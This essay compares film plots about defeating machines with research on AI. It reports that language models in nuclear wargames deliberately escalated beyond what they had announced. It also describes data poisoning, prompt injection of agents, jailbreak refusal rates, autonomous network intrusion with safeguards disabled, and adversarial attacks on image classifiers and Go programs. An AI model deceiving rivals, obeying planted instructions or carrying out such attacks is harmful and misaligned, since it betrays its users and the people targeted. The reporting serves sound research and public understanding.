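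These are the best outputs, and the average is much less impressive. In October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 math problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Nine attempts in ten apparently produced no progress. Mathematicians don't mind, because a correct proof is worth having however many attempts failed first.

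One version of the premise cannot be tested this way. Some philosophers think that creating something requires an intention or an experience to express, so a machine without an inner life could not create even if it wrote a perfect symphony. They may be right about what creating means, but VIKI could defeat Spooner with an original plan whether or not she had anything to express.

The most defensible version of the claim that a machine cannot create is that its ideas lack variety. Language models tend to return to the same few ideas, and several copies of one model may all overlook the same possibility. Lanning could have used this weakness, because a plan that one copy failed to foresee might get past the others too. But he could not have counted on it, because VIKI could have raised the sampling temperature, given a thousand copies different instructions and kept the one answer that explained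 why a roboticist would want a detective who hates robots to investigate his death.

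## The machine learns that war cannot be won: WarGames

Spooner has to destroy VIKI because nobody can talk her out of her plan. In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), the computer survives because a teenager and an old scientist teach it that war cannot be won.

The military gave a computer, WOPR, control of America's nuclear missiles after a surprise drill in which many launch crews refused to turn their keys. David Lightman, a schoolboy in Seattle, reaches it by accident while dialling phone numbers in search of a games company, and he starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. WOPR can't tell the game from a real war. It fills the military's screens with imaginary Soviet missiles, and when the officers hold their fire, it starts working out the launch codes. They can't unplug it, because that would launch all the missiles. President Reagan saw the film the weekend it opened and asked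 his top general whether anyone could really break into the military's computers that way.

David and Stephen Falken, who designed WOPR, get it to play noughts and crosses against itself, and game after game ends in a draw. WOPR then runs through all its plans for nuclear war, finds that none has a winner, and calls off the attack. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play" and offers Falken a game of chess.

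### Why noughts and crosses ends in a draw

WOPR is right that noughts and crosses ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Half of the proof, that the second player cannot force a win, doesn't require checking any moves. Suppose the second player had a method that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow the same method, since an extra cross never does any harm. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

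The first player can't force a win either. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are only three opening moves: a corner, the centre and the middle of a side. The second player can safely answer the centre with a corner, and a corner or side with the centre, and then has to keep blocking. A program can confirm this by working backwards from the finished boards. It marks an unfinished board as a win for the player about to move if some move leads to a win for that player, as a draw if the best move leads to a draw, and otherwise as a loss. There are only 765 positions if rotations and reflections count as the same, and the empty board comes out as a draw.

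A string of draws between two copies of one program proves less than checking every position, since both copies might miss the same winning move. WOPR could have done that check for noughts and crosses, but in war it can test only the scenarios it has generated.

The slogan of WarGames, "the only winning move is not to play", doesn't follow from noughts and crosses. Someone who plays perfectly never loses, and wins if the opponent makes a bad enough mistake, so refusing to play gains nothing. Refusing makes sense in a nuclear war because a war without a winner kills millions of people on both sides.

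### Why a nuclear crisis is a different game

Noughts and crosses is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In a nuclear crisis both sides can lose, and both are better off if they avoid a war. Game theorists often model such a crisis as a game of chicken. The numbers here are invented, and they make war a hundred times worse than humiliation.

| | South backs down | South stands firm |
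|---|---|---|
| North backs down | North 0, South 0 | North −1, South +1 |
| North stands firm | North +1, South −1 | North −100, South −100 |

Let *p* be the chance that South stands firm. If North also stands firm, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*. If it backs down, its expected payoff is −*p*. Standing firm is therefore better whenever *p* is below 1%. North's leaders may know that nobody would win a war and still refuse to back down, because they expect South to give way. If South's leaders expect the same of North, both sides stand firm and go to war.

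Players of noughts and crosses also see every mark and take turns, but governments in a crisis have to guess what the other side is doing. A government that believes missiles are already on their way may fire because it thinks it has nothing left to lose. That nearly happens in *WarGames*, where the American officers prepare to answer an attack that doesn't exist.

Whether a result is a draw also depends on what the players want. If the second player in tic-tac-toe only wanted to stop the first from winning, a full board with no line of three would be a victory. Under WOPR's scoring, none of its simulated wars has a winner, but a ruler willing to lose ten cities to destroy a rival might consider some of them won.

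WOPR gives up because it can't win, not because it decides that killing people is wrong. If one of its plans had worked, the same reasoning would have led it to launch. The film still makes it easy to believe the more comforting idea that a machine that reasons well enough will reach the humane conclusion once a person shows it the right example.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, against one another and against copies of themselves. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced what it intended to do. It then separately chose what it would actually do, from 30 options between complete surrender and a nuclear attack on the enemy's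 capital and cities.

The models often did not do what they had announced. GPT-5.2 and Claude acted as announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Claude was reliable while the stakes were low, but 70% of its actions around the nuclear threshold went further than it had announced. At least some of this was deliberate. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a post about the study that takes its title from the film's best-known line, Payne quotes Claude's private reasoning that when a rival expects restraint, a sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation".

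Payne reports that the models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic attacks on the enemy's homeland and cities in 76%. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because it appears to count every choice at or above the level of a limited strike, and two of the options above that level are threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents raised its choice to the maximum.

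No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option the models chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne doesn't count this as accommodation or withdrawal, although a side that had advanced would have had to pull back.

The rules and instructions gave the models little reason to make concessions. Territory went to whichever side chose the more aggressive action, and a big enough lead won the game. Payne had in effect made the crisis zero-sum, like noughts and crosses. In the instructions, he also warned that backing down would bring disaster, and in one scenario he wrote that success required "decisive nuclear action".

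Deadlines mattered too. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Its reasoning ability was the same in both cases, but the deadline left it no time to recover by other means, although the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

The wargame in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the objective causes escalation. AI players that set their own aims found ways out of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and did so again after one side received extra tactical weapons. When that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking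 from a list, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

### Asking the same question five times

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It used 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and ran every version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 responses.

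In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and almost all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of any model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

This result conflicts with Payne's 95% less than it seems to, because Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of such games would include at least one. The remaining difference probably has more to do with Payne's scoring and dramatic instructions, and with each model having to respond to the other's attacks.

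The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of the prompts. Part of the variation must come from the temperature setting, which allowed some randomness. Even so, WOPR's decision not to launch would be less reassuring if it might have launched on the next run. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

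Two of the eight models refused to cooperate with arms-control agreements about 70% of the time, though a model that had learned WOPR's lesson might be expected to favour arms control. All eight almost always opposed acquiring nuclear weapons.

The models had to pick from a list, which hid some of what they would have recommended. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, typically to combine options or attach conditions. Human experts didn't answer the same questions, so we don't know whether people would have made fewer threats or been more consistent.

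*Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a post by Scale AI, which helped build the test, opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of those decisions, which rules out giving an AI the role WOPR has in the film. But a model could still draft the options a president chooses from.

### When one side can win

WOPR stops only because it can't win, and none of these experiments isolates that weakness in its reasoning. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) isolated it by having nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game, where launching guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. In one version, the country was so far ahead that it would win without launching.

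Four of the models launched in all 30 English runs of that version, and Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40%. This rate was 93% with an added instruction to write out all its analysis in English, and 37% with the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning included words such as "civilians" or "excessive", and in 11 of the other 17.

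So more reasoning didn't reliably bring restraint, and in this case it seems to have made the model better at pursuing its assigned goal, which was to win a board game. Touchent presented the problem that way because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The prompt also didn't mention casualties. A model that launches in a board game may simply be playing well, whereas WOPR treated a real war as a game.

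### Showing the machine an example

The premise also gives people a role, because Falken and David have to supply the lesson. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried something similar with a small model, Mistral-7B, which played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Adding 50 words of advice from research on escalation lowered the average escalation score by only 8%. Telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before it acted lowered the score by 57%. Nuclear actions, which had occurred about six times in ten games, disappeared.

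This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer such a system with words, but the persuasion in the film is different. Falken and David never mention peace. They give WOPR a children's game and let it work out the rest. Elbaum and Panter more or less told the model which conclusion to aim for. Giving it advice from research, which was closer to a lesson, had little effect. Simply making the model's choices less random cut escalation by 48%, so some of its aggression may have been closer to noise than to strategy.

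All these results come from role play with particular models, many of which companies have since replaced. The results also depend on what the models were trained on. League and Dawson quote two other analysts, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame escalation on training text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy, with much less about calming a crisis. That text also includes a great deal of fiction, and almost certainly many discussions of *WarGames*. If a model ended a simulated crisis with the line "the only winning move is not to play", we couldn't easily tell whether it had reached that conclusion by reasoning or repeated it from the film.

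## A virus uploaded at the last minute: Independence Day and Mission: Impossible

In Roland Emmerich's *Independence Day* (1996), the plan to defeat the invaders depends on hacking, which nobody in *WarGames* tries as a way to stop WOPR. Aliens in saucers 15 miles wide burn the world's major cities, and their force fields stop even a nuclear missile. David Levinson, a television technician, gets the idea of giving the aliens' computers a virus when his father tells him to get off a cold floor before he catches something. He and a Marine pilot fly a captured alien fighter into the mothership and upload the virus, and the force fields fail worldwide.

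The enemy in Independence Day is alive, and the virus infects only its computers. People still do most of the fighting. A pilot has to bring down a saucer by crashing his jet into its main weapon, and a nuclear missile destroys the mothership.

*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) uses a similar trick against an AI called the Entity, which has taken over eight of the world's nine nuclear arsenals. It plans to wipe out humanity and survive in an underground data vault in South Africa. The secret agent Ethan Hunt dives to a sunken submarine to fetch the Entity's source code. His friend Luther has written a "poison pill", hostile software to join to that code. GamesRadar+'s *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning ending explained* recounts that Hunt connects the two in mid-air while his parachute burns. In the vault, a pickpocket called Grace captures the Entity by pulling out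 a data drive within a 100-millisecond window. The film ends with the Entity in Hunt's hands, trapped but not destroyed.

Both films follow H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians crush the British army and then die of ordinary bacteria. Wells explains that Mars has no bacteria, so the Martians never developed resistance, while humans acquired theirs through countless deaths. Nobody in the novel plans or expects this outcome. The films replace the bacteria with a computer virus and credit a clever person with the victory, so they rely on an assumption about human cleverness that Wells didn't need.

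They also made the biology harder. Many bacteria can grow on any suitable food, which might include a dead Martian. A virus needs the machinery inside its host's cells to reproduce, so it normally has to fit its host closely. A computer virus has the same problem, because it does nothing until the target carries out its instructions.

### What the plan needs

A single decisive virus has to meet five conditions.

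| Condition | *Independence Day* | *The Final Reckoning* |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the machine | The mothership lets the captured fighter dock | The Entity enters the vault, where Grace is waiting |
| A flaw | One infection can switch off the force fields | The poison pill works on the source code |
| Code that runs on the target | Researchers have had the fighter since 1947 | Luther writes the pill for the Entity |
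| One copy that matters | The mothership passes the virus to every saucer | The Entity has only one refuge from nuclear war |
| An opponent that doesn't notice in time | The aliens don't inspect the fighter | Grace is quick enough |

Getting into a computer system is often easier than films suggest. Several AI models reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. The aliens make a comparable mistake when they admit a fighter that has been missing for 49 years, like a company that never cancelled a former employee's password.

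Flaws are plentiful too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the makers of Linux, the software at the core of most internet servers, patched more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. But that figure counts flaws that were fixed, and an attacker who saves a flaw for the final battle may find that a recent update removed it. Most flaws also give an intruder only a foothold. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a practice network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, and estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

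The virus must also consist of instructions that the target can carry out. A program built for an iPhone's processor won't run on an ordinary Windows PC, even though people designed both and published manuals for them. Levinson has about a day to write for an unfamiliar processor without a manual. The script gives him some help, since he has already decoded a countdown that the aliens sent through Earth's satellites, the researchers have a whole alien ship to examine, and he switches off its force field in a test. But reading a countdown is much easier than programming the computer that sent it. The aliens must also have kept their software compatible since 1947. There is some precedent for this on Earth, where many PC programs from the 1980s still run on modern processors.

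The source code in *The Final Reckoning* raises a different difficulty. Changing a program's original text does nothing to copies that are already running, just as changing a cookbook's manuscript doesn't alter the copies already sold. The change reaches the running copies only if they later take an update from the altered original. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had used this method by hiding hostile code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, which as many as 18,000 customers had installed. For the same method to work on the Entity, however, it would have to be taking its updates from the memory stick that Hunt recovered from the seabed.

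The Entity has presumably also learned a great deal since the submarine sank. Today's AI systems store what they have learned as numbers, which set the strengths of their connections, and the source code that runs them can be short. A programmer who had the code without those numbers would have only an untrained system to poison.

### Copies and backups

The plan depends most on there being only one copy that matters, which is rarely true of software. Organisations routinely keep several copies of anything they can't do without, at least one in another building and ideally one disconnected from the network. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom often attack the backups first, because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay.

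The BFI's review of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* describes the Entity as spreading through the internet, which should make it almost impossible to catch. The script gets around this by making the Entity enter a vault before nuclear war destroys the other computers. The war gives it a good reason to send a copy to the vault, but no reason to delete its other copies first. A photograph you email to someone stays on your phone as well. If Grace took the vault's copy, the Entity could call off the war and keep running on the other computers.

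Some developers of real AI systems publish their models for anyone to download, and they can't recall the copies afterwards. In tests by the AI Security Institute in 2025, such models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best ones. If someone had destroyed every copy of the leading model that year, people could still have run downloaded models about as capable as the previous year's leading model.

Backups are less of a problem for the plot of *Independence Day*, because the virus only has to keep the force fields down for the length of an air battle. If the aliens needed three hours to restore their software, they would be killed before they finished. Real computers have also failed together because they accepted software from a single source, as the saucers do from the mothership. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines,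 and some organisations took days to recover.

Real malware can also take its target by surprise. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant while showing the operators normal readings. The plant had no connection to the internet, and the program probably got in on a USB stick. But its makers spent years on it and knew exactly which equipment they were attacking. It wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges, and Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

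One real rescue came much closer to the films. In May 2017 the WannaCry program spread around the world, locking files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher, noticed that it kept trying to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address for about ten dollars so that he could track the infections. WannaCry was programmed to stop whenever that address answered, so he accidentally halted most of its spread. Files it had already locked stayed locked, and within days other people had released versions that his address did not stop. A superior machine could presumably make that kind of repair itself, which WannaCry could not.

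### A hundred milliseconds

Grace's task in the vault is physically implausible. Most people need 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and roughly 150 when they hear a sound. She has 100 milliseconds to notice the signal and remove the drive.

Athletics officials treat a reaction that fast as impossible. Sensors in the starting blocks measure when each sprinter begins to push, and officials assume that anyone who pushes less than 100 milliseconds after the gun must have guessed, which counts as a false start. At the 2022 world championships, the hurdler Devon Allen was disqualified from the final for reacting in 99 milliseconds. Some researchers think the limit is slightly unfair and that a few athletes can react in about 85. But these athletes are trained, are waiting for one loud noise, and only have to start moving in that time, while Grace has to finish.

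Grace can't rely on anticipation, because she can't know when Ethan, under a burning parachute, will get two gadgets to fit together. Drummers hit a beat to within a few hundredths of a second because they know when it is coming, and a pickpocket chooses her moment instead of waiting for a signal. If Grace knew only that the gadgets would connect within the next minute, and pulled the drive at a random moment, her chance of hitting the right tenth of a second would be 0.1/60, or one in 600.

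The odds in the script are worse. SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained* quotes the plan's chance of success as "one in a trillion". The audience hears that the plan is almost hopeless and then sees it work, much as events that Spock calls impossible keep happening.

A machine could easily meet the same deadline. An ordinary processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 300 million cycles in 100 milliseconds. In that time, light travels about 20,000 kilometres through an optical fibre, halfway round the Earth, so the Entity could in principle warn a copy of itself on almost any continent before Grace moved. The team distrusts digital technology, which is partly why Hunt chases the villain in an old biplane. But a simple switch with no internet connection could have disconnected the drive on time.

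The drive would be too slow. It is a "5D" optical drive, and a real technology of that name stores data as tiny structures in glass. In 2021 researchers at the University of Southampton reported a writing speed of about 230 kilobytes a second. An AI with a trillion connection strengths, at two bytes each, would take up two million megabytes and need about 100 days to save at that speed.

### Who is the better hacker

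Luther and Levinson each write a program that defeats a far more advanced computer. The premise is that people are better hackers than the machine, or at least that the machine can't find and fix its own weaknesses first.

This was reasonable to believe until recently. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The target network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had included a route for the attacker to find.

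The AI Security Institute then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, with help from a security firm. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a company network whose builders had worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

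| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was about $11 an hour, less than the British minimum wage. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks.

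The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The missing safeguards matter a great deal for judging what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, but much less for judging the films, because a hostile machine would hardly refuse to carry out its own attack.

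The institute's results also don't include a team of human experts attacking the same network, so they can't show that the models are better than the best people. Models still fail many challenges in other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 of them. Even so, a screenwriter can no longer assume that only humans are good at hacking.

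In the films people attack and the machine defends, which may give the people an advantage. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September 2026 that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. A company, for example, has to worry that an automatic defence will shut down its own payroll. But the Entity could defend itself without anyone's permission, and a machine that can find a route through a well-built network can also find and close routes into its own systems. Human attackers could use AI too, but that AI might be a better hacker than any of them.

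Real attacks with AI don't much resemble a single brilliant stroke either. The UK's cyber agency has seen a marked rise in them since September, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none used a new kind of weakness. AI gives the attackers speed, scale and persistence, and they do best against organisations that have neglected basic security.

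### Planted data and hostile instructions

AI systems do have some weaknesses that would suit a screenwriter better than a virus. One is that developers collect much of the training text from the internet, where anyone could plant documents that teach a model to misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase. Souly and colleagues tested this in "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025). About 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase, and larger models trained on far more text needed no more documents than small ones. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

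This is the closest thing in real AI to Wells's bacteria. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so making more copies gives no protection, and the owner may not know about it. But nobody can plant it at the last minute, because the text has to be in place before training, perhaps months before anyone knows that the model is dangerous. The text also has to survive the developer's filtering. A model trained on other text would not share the weakness. Once people saw what the phrase did, they could block it or go back to an older model, and a machine that managed its own systems could do the same.

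Agents are also vulnerable to strangers' instructions in the web pages, emails and documents they read as they work. An agent may obey these instructions as if they came from its user. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never eliminate this problem, because a language model has no firm boundary between text it should obey and text it should only read.

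Users can also talk a model out of its rules, though this is getting harder. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, on test requests designed to trick models into helping with forbidden hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% and Astra refused 91.5%, or all but about one in twelve.

A hostile instruction affects only the agents that read it, and it doesn't work every time. Suppose a message had a 90% chance of stopping each agent, which would be remarkably high, and the enemy was running 100 agents. If they responded independently, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The real chance would be higher because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, but any agent that escaped could restart the others and warn them about the message.

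The stopped agents might not belong to the enemy. People now let agents read their email and run their software, and a stranger can turn a helpful agent against its owner with the same kind of instruction that would stop a hostile one.

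## When people really did outwit a machine: a cardboard box and a Go board

The family in the animated film *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) also plan to stop their enemy with a piece of code, but their pug works better. PAL, a phone assistant whose maker has just replaced it, sends robots to round up everyone on Earth. When the robots look at the Mitchells' dog, Monchi, they can't tell whether he is a dog, a pig or a loaf of bread, and they break down. The family use Monchi, and later a home video of him, against an army of robots. Katie, the daughter, destroys PAL by dropping its phone into a glass of water.

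A real program that sorts pictures would not break down. It gives every category on its list a score, turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100, and reports the category with the highest percentage. If Monchi came out as 40% dog, 35% pig and 25% bread, it would report a dog. Pugs aren't a hard case, because ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to train and compare such programs, has separate categories for pugs, hogs and French loaves.

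Such programs fail, but they usually give a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. To exploit this, someone has to find out what the program gets wrong. A squad of US Marines once did so with a cardboard box, and researchers did so on a Go board.

### Eight Marines and a person detector

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at an American think tank, tells the Marines' story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, from the military news site Task & Purpose, quotes much of his account. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a system to warn infantry squads when people approached them in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply it with examples. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the system's robot without being detected.

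Eight Marines tried to evade the system, and it didn't detect any of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box. "You could hear them giggling the whole time," Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

A program like this learns whichever features pick out the people in its training examples. For six days, those people had been walking, so an upright outline and moving legs were probably enough. A somersaulting Marine shows neither, and a box hides the two men under it. Nothing in the program's training showed that ignoring a box could be a mistake. Engineers call this problem distributional shift, because the range of cases in use differs from the range in training.

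A sentry who had only seen people walk would still challenge a moving, giggling box, because he knows that boxes don't move by themselves and that people hide. A much simpler machine might also have done better than the robot. A porch light's motion sensor responds to anything warm that moves, so it would probably have detected the somersaulting pair before they touched the robot.

The story is an anecdote about an early system with a narrow task. We can't tell how much the disguises helped without knowing how often the detector missed Marines who walked up to it undisguised. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't show what AI could do in 2023, and programs that interpret images have improved much since. A current chatbot shown a photograph of a cardboard box with boots sticking out will usually point out that somebody is underneath.

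*Man vs. Machine*, a newsletter post by Future Proof Me, drew a larger lesson: "machines are predictable. Men, when you let them loose… aren't." The post concludes that the Marines won with imagination and that nobody can write code for human creativity. It also moves the event to 2023, the year Scharre's book came out, and replaces the fir tree with branches taped to a Marine's limbs.

The Marines only had to do something the engineers hadn't filmed. They didn't have to be unpredictable, and their ideas weren't new. Soldiers carry branches to hide their numbers in *Macbeth*, and the hero of the *Metal Gear* video games sneaks around under a cardboard box. People are also easier to predict than they think. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that guessed which of two options a person would choose next. The machines won more often than they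 would have by chance, because the players fell into patterns. A program can avoid such patterns simply by using a random number generator.

Another week of filming, this time with boxes and somersaults, would probably have stopped these tricks from working. The Marines would then have needed new ones, and Scharre expects that people could always think of more.

### Calculating what will fool a program

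Researchers call an input adversarial when someone chooses it to make an AI system fail where it normally succeeds. The Marines chose their disguises by guesswork, but researchers often calculate such inputs.

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a program labelled as a panda with 58% confidence. A digital photograph is a list of numbers that give the colour of each dot. For every number, the researchers calculated whether raising or lowering it would push the program towards a mistake, and changed it very slightly in that direction. The new picture still looked like a panda to people, but the program labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

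The changes work because they all push the program's score in the same direction. If a picture consists of 150,000 numbers, and changing each one shifts the score by only 0.0001, together the changes shift it by 15, which could easily be enough to make the program label a panda a gibbon. Such a picture is the closest real counterpart to the pug, although no ordinary animal would have the right pattern of dots.

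A board game gives an attacker much less freedom than a photograph. In Go, a player can only place a stone or pass.

### The ring on the Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program from 2019 that followed AlphaGo, normally plays far better than any human. Like AlphaGo, it combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, but it learned mostly by playing against itself.

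Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It started by playing more or less at random, and would have learned little from losing every game to the full-strength KataGo. The researchers therefore had it practise first against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. KataGo itself did not learn from these games.

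A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent will play as it would. The attack program instead ran KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not.

The attack program's first successful trick was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attack program left weak stones scattered through KataGo's territory, and KataGo, which estimated that it was far ahead, passed. The attack program then passed too. Human players would normally have agreed that the weak stones were dead, but under the computer rules KataGo used, territory with enemy stones still in it didn't count. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the attack program lost the next 1,000 games.

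They then trained it against the repaired KataGo, and it found a trick that works under anyone's rules:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones that KataGo can easily surround.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones join up in a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside, while KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and removes it from the board, which usually decides the game.

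This is called the cyclic attack, after the ring shape of the captured group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that the team analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved the group at any time before move 189. Someone who had played for a few months might have found some of the saving moves.

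| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attack program won |
|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

When it examines 4,096 positions a move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, it needs more than an hour for each move on a good home computer. Examining more positions helps, but it doesn't eliminate the weakness. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had made its fatal mistake and let it examine a billion possibilities in each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

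The attack program plays Go terribly. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it as a novice, and a beginner on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. As in rock, paper, scissors, beginners can beat the attack program, which beats KataGo, which beats the world's best players.

### A person learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the attack program's games and learned to use the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same Go server, a version of KataGo unaffiliated with the researchers. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

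People who understood why the ring was vulnerable could adapt the attack to other programs instead of just copying moves. The attack program itself won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, because it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. Pelrine used the same idea to beat Leela Zero, and other people later used it against ELF OpenGo and several more programs.

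But a program, not the human players, had found the vulnerability. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised with KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before then. Training the program took the equivalent of about six years on one powerful graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

A machine found the flaw by playing many games against copies of its opponent. A person then learned the ring trick from the machine, rather than thinking of it during the deciding game as a film hero would.

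### Repairs that didn't hold

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. The original attack program soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against KataGo's improved May 2023 version, and it won 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

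In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair. The first was Wu's, which by then included more positions and much more training. For the second, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo could learn from each new attack. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the fault came from the type KataGo used. After each repair, they trained a new attack program.

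| Repaired program | Positions examined per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

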